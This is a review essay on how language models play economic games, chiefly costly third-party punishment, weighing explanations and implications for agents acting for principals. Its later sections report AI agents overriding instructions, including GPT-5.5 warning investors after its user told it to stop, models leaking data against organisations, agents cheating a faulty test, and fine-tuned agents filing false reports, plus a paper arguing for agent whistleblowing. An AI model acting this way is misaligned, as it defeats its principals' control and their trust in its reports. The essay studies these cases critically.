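A more recent experiment changed the weight a model gives to other people's payoffs by altering its activations. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that the researchers derived from the ordinary dictator game. Steering along this direction increased giving, and steering against it reduced giving, including in versions where each token given became 0.25 or 4 tokens for the receiver. Steering also changed investment in the trust game, in which an investor hands money to someone who may or may not return some of it. The average investment was 16.4% of the endowment without steering, 43.2%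 with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. A similar direction for the model's own earnings would allow a direct test of whether DeepSeek-V3 gives those earnings low weight. If strengthening that direction made it punish less at high prices, the model must already have been processing the price.

Some models also try to keep unpaid points when the trade-off doesn't involve fairness. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models played for points, and the prompt attached a stated amount of pain or pleasure to some of the options. Some models went for the most points when the stated pain was mild but gave up points to avoid severe pain. GPT-4o made a similar trade between points and pleasure. The researchers think these results support the hypothesis that some models have a detailed picture of how strongly feelings motivate behavior.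 The results show that unpaid models don't always make all-or-nothing choices, but not that the points mattered to the models themselves, since a model could use such a picture to play a character convincingly.

### Incentives and costly habits

Zhou and colleagues tested four policies in ProSim: economic incentives, moral appeals, rules backed by penalties, and information about what others had chosen. Economic incentives affected people more than models, while the rules had the most consistent effect across models. The 54 people and the agents rated their intentions in response to the same descriptions, so the incentives were presumably imaginary for the people too. If so, the absence of real money cannot explain why people responded more to them.

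A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 reported the highest willingness before any incentive, which left it less room to rise on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models that responded reliably to incentives, started lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that incentives and other policies may have had little effect on recycling because initial willingness was already high.

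An agent can also face a real loss that doesn't involve money. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a small model, Gemma-3 4B, in a group with two GPT-5-nano agents to answer difficult exam questions. The GPT-5-nano agents shared their solutions only if Gemma's messages followed an unstated rule, such as including a particular symbol. The group's members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. A second model edited Gemma's messages to fit what it had inferred about the rule, and it often copied the habits too.

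The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the others wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Both the newcomer and the editing model were told about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with nearly all the editing models, whereas a selective imitator would have kept the rule and dropped the wordy habits. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models, lost more than half of its performance on both measures. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 experiment in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

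Words used on a sonnet are no longer available for the answer, so copying had a consequence for the models that paying to punish lacks. If the agents kept copying anyway, giving models something to lose would not be enough to make them weigh costs as people do. However, Wynn and colleagues infer the continued copying indirectly, from a fall in performance that was largest for the models that had copied the most before. A single sonnet can use up half of the 200-word limit, so a model could copy less often than before and still do much worse. Some of the enforced rules also concern length, and the limit could make those impossible to follow. Counting the sonnets, and testing the same limit without any habits that use many words, would help show whether the models failed to take the lost words into account or just found it hard to write a good answer in 200 words.

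## Proposed explanations and how well each fits the evidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models punished so strictly because they had learned a rule that unfairness deserves punishment and because they had nothing real to lose. Their experiments also provide evidence on whether an emotion-like state drives the choice to punish. Other research suggests that models might recall published experiments, exaggerate effects that psychologists have found in people, or react to the moral tone of words such as "punish". Several of these explanations could be true at once, but none fits all the results.

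### A rule about unfairness

A model may treat the game as a question with a correct answer, which Liu and colleagues call a "correct-answer" bias. Its training text contains many statements that unfairness is wrong, and its developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. When shown an unequal split, it answers "punish" much as it would answer a quiz question, and the cost of punishing makes little difference.

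Similar behaviour appears when researchers rerun psychology experiments on models. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), some replications yielded no effect size because the model gave the same answer in every condition, a pattern the researchers call a correct-answer effect. Completely uniform answers seem to be uncommon, though. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments and found them in fewer than 3% of their replications.

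DeepSeek-V3 follows the rule "punish every unequal split" almost exactly, but only when it also has to rate its emotions. A rule about the right answer should not depend on whether the model is asked for those ratings. o3-mini fits the rule poorly even when it rates its emotions, since it usually accepted a 16:14 split when punishing cost the most.

The explanation could still hold if the models learned a vaguer rule, to punish clearly unfair splits, and if rating their emotions makes them count more splits as clearly unfair. But a rule whose threshold can shift can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the threshold separately. They could ask a model in a fresh conversation whether splits such as 16:14 are unfair, and check whether its answers predict which splits it punishes.

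Researchers could also vary the reason for the inequality. The two players in Liu and colleagues' game earn the 30 points together. If the divider had done slightly more of the work, many people would call a 16:14 split fair. A model following a rule against inequality would still punish that split, whereas a model following a rule against unfairness would accept it.

### Emotion-like states and patterns in training text

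Unlike a simple rule, emotion explains why models punish more when asked to rate their feelings. On this account, an unfair split triggers an internal state resembling anger, which leads the model both to report bad feelings and to punish, and rating the feeling strengthens its influence. The account would be wrong if researchers suppressed that state during ordinary play and the model punished just as often.

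Liu and colleagues' experiment with and without ratings does not rule out patterns inherited from training text, despite their stronger claim that it does. A model could have learned from that text that people who express anger go on to punish.

For example, suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 stories about bystanders who see an unfair split. In 200 of them the bystander voices anger, and 120 of those bystanders punish. In the other 800 the bystander voices no anger, and 80 punish. A model that reproduced these frequencies would punish 20% of the time if a researcher asked only for its decision, because 200 of the 1,000 bystanders punish. If the researcher first asked how it felt and it wrote that it was angry, it would punish 60% of the time, three times as often, even though it was still only continuing the text in the usual way.

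The experiment is evidence against the simpler explanation that the models' choices depend only on the split and the price of punishing. Asking for ratings changed the choices without changing either of these. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the decisions were not "pre-programmed reflexes" in that narrow sense. But they are wrong to treat an emotional state and a pattern learned from the training text as alternatives. A model may need some internal representation of anger to predict what angry people write next, so the learned pattern could itself be an emotion-like state.

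Researchers could test whether something like anger exists before the model writes its rating. With an open model such as DeepSeek-V3, they can write the first part of the answer themselves. They could show the model a 20:10 split, fill in a pleasant rating of +20, and let it finish. If the written rating drives the decision to punish, punishment should fall steeply. If the split has already triggered something like anger, the model should often punish despite the pleasant rating.

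Even direct evidence from inside a model would leave some doubt. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering, which changes a concept inside a model, does not by itself refute the view that models inherit their emotion concepts from human writing. Models use these concepts to predict text, so changing one would change the output even if it was inherited. The paper also points out that a model can represent an emotion as belonging to a fictional character, a user or a persona.

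This second point matters because Liu and colleagues told their agents to forget being an AI and to be the human participant. An agent could therefore represent anger and correctly attribute it to the person it was playing. Removing the personas barely changed the emotion ratings of o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the effect doesn't require a detailed personality. But an agent without a persona is still playing a participant who has feelings to report.

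### Nothing real to lose

Liu and colleagues suggest that language-model agents follow the rule about unfairness more strongly because they have nothing real to lose. This would explain why the cost of punishing has so little effect on DeepSeek-V3's decisions. If this explanation is right, people playing for imaginary points should punish much more like the models than people playing for money do. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their human participants were already playing for very small stakes.

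The larger problem is that none of the agents had anything to lose, so the lack of real stakes cannot explain why they differed from one another, or why the same model punished more when it rated its emotions. It also cannot explain why DeepSeek-R1 spent freely as an observer but gave away almost nothing as a dictator, since the money was imaginary in both roles.

Cui and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against the explanation. They used language models to rerun experiments in which people read about a situation and said what they would think or do. Those people mostly had nothing at stake either, yet the models still showed larger effects. Models can therefore exaggerate human reactions without any difference in stakes. We don't know whether stakes add to the exaggeration in a costly game, because Cui and colleagues left out experiments with group interaction.

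### Recall of published experiments

The punishment game is famous, so the models' training data probably includes accounts of it. A model that matched the prompt to those accounts might simply reproduce the published participants' behavior. In Zurich, about 60% of observers punished at every transfer below half, so if a model reproduced that result accurately, its punishment rate would jump to about 60% at the first unequal split and stay there as the splits became more unequal. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, but at a higher rate, with DeepSeek-V3 punishing between 92% and 100% of unequal splits.

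Less accurate recall of the human experiments fits the evidence better. Textbooks and articles often reduce these experiments to a sentence, such as that people will pay to punish unfairness towards strangers. A model that had learned this summary but not the percentages would punish too often. It would also ignore the price of punishing, since such summaries rarely mention one. However, recalling a summary like this is hard to tell apart from following a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment.

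Cui and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 was recalling published results in their replications. If so, it should have done better on older, freely available and highly cited studies. The table shows the percentage of main effects it replicated.

| | More likely in training text | Less likely in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 or later | 75.0 | 68.2 |
| Open access or behind a paywall | 73.5 | 65.1 |
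| Highly cited or less cited | 72.1 | 73.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, nor were those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 also failed to give accurate information about the articles when the researchers asked. The first two gaps are in the direction expected from recall, so a modest effect is possible. More importantly, an experiment from an article published between 2015 and 2024 is much less famous than the ultimatum game, so a model could have memorized the game but not the experiment.

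Changing the rules of a famous game tests more directly whether a model is only repeating the usual story about it. When Bin Tareaf paid responders for rejecting offers, Qwen3-32B stayed close to the published human cut-off, but several other models did not. None of these studies made a comparable change to third-party punishment. A new version could have punishing an unfair divider also take money from the person treated unfairly. A model that was only repeating the usual story should still punish.

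### A general tendency to exaggerate

The models' strictness may be one case of a general tendency to show stronger effects than people do in experiments, whether or not fairness is involved. Cui and colleagues (2025, *Nature Computational Science*) gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 the original materials from scenario experiments published in five psychology and management journals. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, usually in a stronger form. They also showed a statistically significant main effect in 68–83% of the cases where people had shown none.

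Cui and colleagues describe the models' effects as two to three times the size of people's. That figure comes from converting each correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55, but one of 0.95 becomes 1.83, so a few near-perfect results raise the average a great deal. GPT-4's average $z$ was 0.515, almost double the human 0.266. Its average correlation was 0.336 compared with 0.246, which is only 37% higher. The exaggeration is clear on both scales, but "two to three times" describes only one of them.

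An effect can look larger because the experimental groups differ more or because answers vary less within each group. Both happened in DeepSeek-V3, where the differences between groups were on average 234% larger than in people and the spread of answers within groups was 44% smaller.

The researchers had rewritten the prompts for about a third of the studies, sometimes to highlight a detail that a model seemed to overlook. This could have inflated the effects, but GPT-4's effects were no more inflated in those studies than in the others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that in a separate set of 70 survey experiments, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.85 with the human effects but were also too large.

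Cui and colleagues state in their abstract that models replicated significantly fewer studies on race, gender and ethics. For GPT-4 this was true of race and gender, but the regression shows no reliable difference for ethics, either in how often effects replicated or in how much the model inflated them. There is therefore no good reason to expect models to exaggerate less in a game about punishing unfairness.

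To see how well exaggeration fits the punishment game, the punishment rates from Liu and colleagues' experiment can be turned into three effects, in percentage points:

| | Rise from equal to unequal splits | Rise from 16:14 to 20:10 | Fall from free to 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 42 | 52 |
| o3-mini | 81 | 25 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 8 | about 1 |
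| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 16 | −9 |

The first column looks just like the replications. The difference between equal and unequal splits is about three times as large as in people for every model except GPT-3.5. The other two columns seem to show the opposite of exaggeration, because the severity of the unfairness and the cost of punishing it both matter less to the models than to people.

The ceiling problem can explain why the columns disagree for the two reasoning models. Measured in odds, price affected both models more than it affected people, as expected if the models exaggerate people's response to price. DeepSeek-V3 accepted too few unequal splits for a fair test. GPT-3.5 does not fit this explanation because it punished more as the price rose, while people punished less.

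Exaggeration also accounts for two smaller results. Asking for emotion ratings seems to have made people somewhat more punitive, and it had a larger effect on every model except o3-mini. Personality traits predicted punishment better among the agents than among the people whose traits the agents had been given. No other explanation covers as many of the findings, but this one leaves open why models exaggerate. A learned rule or a stereotyped idea of how people behave could each produce the pattern.

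### The tone of the words

People's choices in economic games depend on what the games and their options are called. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) describes several examples. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game". Responders in an ultimatum game rejected more low offers when the option read "reject the proposer's offer" than when it read "decrease the proposer's payoff". If models learn mainly from words, these names might influence them more than they influence people.

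To try to quantify tone, Capraro and colleagues collected 61 sets of instructions from dictator games with human players and had GPT-4 estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positive each action would sound to people in the country concerned. They then calculated $\Delta S$, which measures how much better the generous actions sounded than the selfish one. This is normally the score for giving half minus the score for giving nothing. If giving everything scored higher than giving half, they used the average of those two scores instead of the score for half. In one experiment, wording about "giving" scored 4.5 for giving nothing, 6 for half and 5.5 for everything, so $\Delta S$ was 1.5. Wording about "taking" scored 2, 3.5 and 5.5, so $\Delta S$ was 2.5, mostly because the selfish action sounded much worse. Across the studies, each extra point of $\Delta S$ went with an increase of about 8 percentage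 points in the rate of generous behaviour.

GPT-4 rated the wording in this study but did not play, so the result concerns people's choices and cannot show that tone affects models' choices. It does show that GPT-4 detects differences in tone that matter to people, which the explanation requires.

Under this explanation, models are swayed toward punishing because "punish" sounds righteous or "accept" sounds complicit. If so, renaming the options should change the models' punishment rates more than people's. Teo came closest to testing this by renaming fines, but he reported how much agents contributed, not how much they fined one another.

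The tone of the option names cannot explain the effect of the emotion ratings, because the names were the same with and without the ratings. It also does not explain why one model punishes more than another, but it could contribute to the gap between models and people. The human participants were native Chinese speakers and probably read the game in Chinese, whereas the published prompts are in English, so the words for "punish" and "accept" may have differed in tone.

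### Whether strict punishers also divide things equally

Liu and colleagues' label, "hyper-fair", suggests that the models care unusually strongly about equality. If so, they should also favour equality when they divide things between other people. Two groups of researchers have tested how models do this, but not on any of the four models Liu and colleagues used.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-70B problems from a 2007 study of people. Each problem lists how much several people value some objects and asks for the fairest division. In the following problem there are also 5 units of money to hand out:

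| | Object A | Object B | Object C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving A to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3 produces values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to person 2 makes all three equal. Just over 55% of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did. Giving each object to whoever values it most produces a higher total, 140 instead of 135, but leaves person 1 with at most the money.

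Across the problems, the models rarely produced the most equal division unless it had some other attraction. More often, they produced divisions in which nobody preferred another person's share. The equal division above fails this standard because person 3 values their own object at 45 and person 1's at 50.

The models may have failed to find the equal divisions rather than rejected them. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time. When the models had to produce the division themselves, telling them to care about minimizing inequality did not help much, and even GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17% of its answers. The models' written explanations suggest that they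 failed because they handed out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely leads to equality.

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used thousands of randomly generated problems and found that models told to divide objects "fairly" prioritized total value. Suppose Ann values each of four objects at 10 and Ben values each at 6. Giving Ann all four produces a total of 40, while giving each person two produces 32. The study measured fairness by comparing how much Ben values his own share with how much he values Ann's share after one object is removed from it. If Ben gets nothing, the score is zero. If he gets two objects, he values his share at 12 and Ann's reduced share at 6, which gives the maximum score.

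On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved 94% of the highest possible total value but 36% on this measure of fairness. GPT-4o's figures were 92% and 35%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 94% and 17%. A standard algorithm for fair division scored 86% and 100%, so the models achieved slightly more total value but were much less fair.

When there were as many objects as people, however, the models tended to give everyone one object, even if this lowered the total. They also did better on real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. The instructions told the models to answer without any reasoning, which favours shortcuts. Giving each object to whoever values it most takes one comparison per object, so a high total may be a by-product of the easiest method.

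Cookson and colleagues restated their fairness criterion as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or sharing. GPT-4o and Gemini then followed the criterion even when this substantially lowered the total, which they had not done when the wording included "fair". Claude still favoured the total. For at least two of the models, then, moral wording brought in an idea of fairness different from the one the researchers had defined.

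These results make it doubtful that strict punishment and equal division come from one disposition. An observer in the punishment game chooses between two ready-made options, as GPT-4o and Claude did when they picked equal divisions from a menu. But punishing a 16:14 split makes it less equal, and if the price is $c$, it also lowers the three players' total from 40 points to $24-c$. A model that cared only about the total, or only about equality between the two other players, would never punish.

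A model could still favor equality in general and punish people who violate it. The clearest evidence against this is that DeepSeek-R1 gave little in the dictator game, although it was dividing its own money there. Having DeepSeek-V3 divide 30 points between two strangers, with nothing for itself, could settle the question for at least that model. If it always chose 15:15, it could be applying the same standard when it divides and when it punishes, but if it often chose another split, "hyper-fair" would describe only how it punishes.

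### The comparison with child development

Liu and colleagues order their models from GPT-3.5 through DeepSeek-V3 to the two reasoning models. They compare this progression to child development, in which reactions are categorical and emotional at first and gradually come to depend on costs and benefits. On this view, more advanced models weigh costs better and behave more like adults.

Research on children does not fit the early part of that sequence well. Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken reported in 2015 that six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, punished unfair divisions more than fair ones, and that children punished less when punishing was costly to them. A 2025 study led by McAuliffe found costly punishment of unfair sharing among children in six societies. Liu and colleagues cite the 2015 experiment as evidence that people punish less as the cost rises. So children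 who have only just begun to punish unfairness already respond to the cost, whereas DeepSeek-V3 hardly does.

If models developed as children supposedly do, the earliest model should depend most on emotion and the later ones less. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Emotion had the least influence on GPT-3.5, more on DeepSeek-V3 and the most on the two reasoning models, which it influenced much more than it did people. They acknowledge that these models remain mostly emotion-driven, but the analogy with child development does not account for the increase.

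Newer models do not consistently match people more closely. On Liu and colleagues' measure of distance from people, where lower numbers mean a closer match, GPT-3.5, from January 2024, scored 19.0, and o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 4.7. Two later models scored worse than o3-mini, with DeepSeek-V3, from March 2025, at 8.9 and DeepSeek-R1, from May 2025, at 5.9. The scores show a consistent improvement only when the models are sorted by type instead of date.

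Four models from two companies cannot establish a trajectory. They differ in training data, method and date, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either of its models. GPT-3.5 also played under special instructions. The two DeepSeek models make the best pair, because DeepSeek made R1 by training the V3 base model to reason. R1 responded more to price than V3 did, but that is only one comparison. Teo tested a cleaner series, six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found that whom the models fined did not change steadily with size.

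Models may not behave more like people as they become more capable. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Kitadai and colleagues in which agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to what people did. For an observer who wants only money, the optimum is never to pay for punishment. A model whose punishment rate was falling steadily towards zero would closely match people if it was tested when the rate was near the human figure of 35%.

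## What the differences mean for aligning and using models

Suppose an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 holds 10 points that belong to its principal. It sees a 16:14 split and spends 9 of those points to remove all 16 of the divider's. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model made this choice about nine times in ten, but with its own points. Whether the choice is an alignment failure depends on what the model should be aligned with.

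### Four standards for one decision

One possible target for a model is average human behaviour. Given the same split and price, 9% of people paid to punish. A single punishment therefore doesn't show that a model differs from people, but punishing 92% of the time clearly does. The human average is an odd standard for an agent that handles someone else's points, because an agent that matched it perfectly would still spend 9 points on punishment in about one case in eleven.

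People may endorse norms that they don't follow. Someone might admire a bystander who gives up 9 points for a stranger but never do it herself. She might also judge the bystander differently if the points belonged to someone else. Liu and colleagues recorded choices and feelings, not approval, so we can't use their data to determine how well the agent's behavior matches the norms people endorse.

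Judging the agent by its principal's wishes gives a clearer answer. She ends up with 1 point instead of 10, for a cause she may not care about. If people's own choices show what they would want from an agent, this agent did what about 9% of people would want and went against the wishes of the other 91%. An agent that follows this standard therefore has to know whom it is acting for, or ask.

A considered ethical standard could be based on total points, desert or deterrence. The punishment cuts the three players' combined points from 40 to 15 and nobody gains any, so anyone who counts only the total will object. Someone who thinks that unfair people deserve punishment may still find this penalty excessive, since the divider kept 1 point more than half and loses 16. The best defence of the punishment is that it could deter unfairness. If dividers knew that observers always punished unequal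 splits, they would split equally and nobody would have to spend points on punishment. But each pair of players in this game appeared only once, so a single punishment could not teach a divider anything.

The standards conflict more when punishing a 20:10 split is free. In that case, 84% of people punished and the principal loses nothing, but the punishment destroys 20 points and helps nobody. A model that always declined to punish would behave less like people but leave more points in total. Liu and colleagues mostly take people as the standard and describe the models' weak response to cost as a deficit, though by other standards people's behaviour might need correcting too.

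### What people expect of an agent

Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou measured norms directly in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. In late 2025, they asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which rewarded them for working out what others consider appropriate. That is closer to a shared norm than a private opinion is.

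The British participants rated dictators who divided £10, either themselves or by delegating the decision to a language model. They considered the equal split the most appropriate in both cases. But they gave lower ratings when the model decided for every split that left the recipient with £7 or less, including the equal split, which scored about 0.2 lower. A stricter standard of fairness can't explain the lower rating for the equal split, because no fairer split was available. Some participants may have disapproved of leaving the decision to a machine.

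The American participants rated a model's rejections in the ultimatum game as no less appropriate overall than a person's. For offers of 0 to 2 out of 10, they rated the model's rejections about 0.1 lower, but this difference was not significant after correcting for testing eleven offers. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't oppose machines that enforce norms. That is a fair reading, though not finding a difference is weaker evidence than finding approval.

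People also reportedly consider it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's, but only when the offer is generous (6 or more out of 10). This finding therefore gives no reason to punish machines more harshly than people for being unfair.

In all these cases, responders rejected offers made to their own side. An agent acting for an observer spends the observer's points on behalf of a stranger, and people may well feel differently about that.

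Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied what people do rather than what they approve of. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, a real person who received the resulting earnings. The table compares how participants treated partners who made their own decisions with how they treated partners for whom ChatGPT decided.

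| | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner (%) | 74 | 62 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 56 | 49 |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt (%) | 76 | 70 |
| Chose the most common option in a coordination game (%) | 69 | 60 |
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer they would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |

In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best, but only if both players do it. The differences are modest, but all of them make agreement or cooperation less likely. They disappeared when participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, even though participants expected others to delegate. People also delegated slightly more often when the other player would not find out (41% versus 38%). Users therefore have some reason to hide that they are using an agent.

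The machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people, may depend on how the agent behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The players exchanged messages before each choice, and those paired with an agent knew it was a machine. Prompts made the agents selfish, always cooperative, or "fair", which meant balancing their own interest against the common interest while slightly favouring their own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with the cooperative ones.

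Some participants seem to have exploited the cooperative agents because nothing they did would change the agents' behaviour. The fair agents occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when promise-breaking was occasional. This doesn't mean that agents should break promises, because the finding comes from a curve that pools the three kinds of agent, which also differed in what they wrote and how intelligent they seemed.

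Dvorak and colleagues' participants could not talk to ChatGPT before they decided, which may be why they treated it worse. Wang and colleagues' fair agents had no way to pay for a punishment and were prompted to put their own interest slightly first, so they are not evidence in favour of hyper-fair agents.

### Bargaining and moderating for someone

Over the sixty rounds, an agent that punishes like DeepSeek-V3 would spend about 150 more of its principal's 600 points than the average person spent, and the principal would get nothing back.

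A bargainer can profit from being strict if the other side knows in advance. When ChatGPT was the responder, people offered it 4.53 on average. An agent that accepted every offer would earn that average per game. An agent that insisted on 5 would earn 5 when the proposer agreed and nothing otherwise, so insisting earns more only if proposers agree more than $4.53/5$, or about 91%, of the time. If proposers learn of the demand only after making an offer, rejecting lower offers mostly loses the agent's principal money.

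Another obstacle is that participants in a study by Dvorak and colleagues reported caring less about equality when a model decided for the other person. If the model were known for rejecting low offers, people making offers to it would have a selfish reason to offer more, but this would not restore their concern for equality.

A moderator is more like the observer, since it judges how other people treat one another. A platform that lets an agent only ban a user or do nothing reproduces the fixed penalty in Liu and colleagues' game. An agent that behaved on such a platform as DeepSeek-V3 did in the game would ban mildly rude users along with abusive ones. Liu and colleagues did not test moderation, and a model might use warnings and short suspensions sensibly if it had them. But asking the agents to rate their feelings made them punish more, which suggests that a designer should not have a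 moderator describe how a post makes it feel before it decides.

### Standing in for human participants

When researchers use models to simulate the people in an experiment, the models should be as envious, inconsistent and stingy as those people. A fifth of people punished an equal split when punishing was free, so about a fifth of simulated participants should do the same, though this behaviour would be a fault in an agent that manages someone's money.

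These differences in punishment would mislead anyone who used the agents to predict people's behaviour. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether charging a fee for complaints would reduce their number, and tests the idea on agents running on DeepSeek-V3. If the agents behaved as they did in the punishment game, they would complain about as often at the highest fee as when complaining was free. In that game, people's rate of punishing unequal splits fell by 52 percentage points as the cost of punishing rose from zero to its highest level.

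Subtracting a constant from DeepSeek-V3's punishment rates would not make them match people's. The model punished in 82% of rounds and people in 35%, so subtracting 47 points from every rate would correct the average but move the rate for equal splits from 0% to −47%. A proper correction needs human data on how people respond to each split and price, and a researcher who has collected those data has less need of the simulation.

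### Policing other agents

Strict agents could also watch other agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which competing agents could report one another for breaking the rules: marketing on social media, chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half of the agents were "bad". Some of these ran on a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice or insecure code, and others were prompted to win at all costs.

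In the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. The fine-tuned bad agents filed false reports against competitors, although their training had not involved reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others.

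Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone helped in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The most dependable system also kept a reliability score for every agent that filed reports:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of reports that passed the check, $f$ is the number that failed, and $k$ sets how heavily false reports count. A newcomer starts at 2/3. With $k=3$, an agent that has filed one valid and one false report scores $3/7$, or 0.43. After five of each it scores $7/53$, or 0.13. If every false report counted the same, instead of more than the last, it would still score 0.30. The system checks an accusation only once the scores of the agents supporting it add up to a threshold, so unreliable agents gradually lose their influence over what gets checked.

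This system came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. A harsher system removed any agent whose report failed the check, so it treated an honest mistake like deliberate abuse. It did best against several kinds of openly abusive agent, but in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.

An agent as strict as DeepSeek-V3 might file many well-meant reports about minor matters. If the check rejected them, the scoring system would reduce the agent's influence without removing it. Ye and Steinhardt did not test such an agent. We can also learn little from their results about cost or severity, because agents gave up nothing to file a report and removal was the only penalty for breaking a rule. They also divided agents into good and bad. They warn that a sophisticated agent could attack the language model that does the checking.

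### Agents that report wrongdoing unasked

Agents have also exposed wrongdoing that nobody asked them to look for. This only loosely resembles third-party punishment, because the agent doesn't pay a stated amount to act and the wrong is usually a crime or a deception rather than a slightly unequal split. These cases can't explain why models punish a 16:14 split, but they show how developers and researchers think about uninvited enforcement.

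Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an automated tool for testing models in simulated situations. In one set of tests, the researchers gave agents routine office work at fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to disclose it. They did so more often when acting autonomously towards a goal that the wrongdoing threatened, and went to outside authorities only when the organisation's leaders were clearly involved. Agents expected to report to a user usually just told the user.

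Some models even tried to expose conduct that the files described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, though less often. Anthropic suggests that they were partly responding to the story's structure. A company that keeps something "under wraps" looks like a villain, and a divider who keeps 16 points in a fairness experiment may look like one too. Anthropic considers such disclosure generally inappropriate for current models because they often have partial information and misunderstand it, and a mistaken leak can violate people's privacy.

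Models differ widely in how often they report a colleague. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of agents coding tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. In a third of the teams, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned this to the user in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat made no reliable difference. A low rate doesn't always reflect tolerance of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had nothing to report because it never opened the teammate's message.

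The Claude agents told the person they were working for, which is a much milder step than acting against that person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which GPT-5.5, working on a company founder's laptop, did act against him. It first helped him send investors a misleading notice. It then found stronger evidence of fraud, passed details to a lawyer and, after the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors. The researchers were looking for striking failures and did not measure how often this one occurred.

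Lynch and colleagues judge that the warning violates OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, which rule out "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". They read both the Model Spec and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's Constitution, as calling for the model to refuse further help instead of acting against the user. An agent that spent its principal's points on punishment without instruction would probably break the same rule. It would not break the rule if its principal had made it the observer in a punishment game, because punishing is one of the two moves it was given.

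Others want agents to have more freedom. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, partly because laws around the world are weak. The disagreement is partly about whose interests an agent should serve, since the paper puts the public interest above the wishes of whoever deploys the agent. It is also about competence, though a model that can't tell clean water from pollution is a poor whistleblower under either view.

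### Proposed remedies

Liu and colleagues propose that training should attach explicit consequences to choices, weight norms by the severity of the violation, make models balance several objectives, and give models interactive experience with social feedback, but they did not test any of these proposals.

Explicit consequences could easily go too far. If the training reward is the number of points the observer keeps, accepting earns 10 and punishing earns $10-c$, so the model should learn never to punish. Some evidence of this danger comes from prompting. When Liu, Shang and colleagues told agents in a public goods game to maximise their earnings, contributions stayed near zero.

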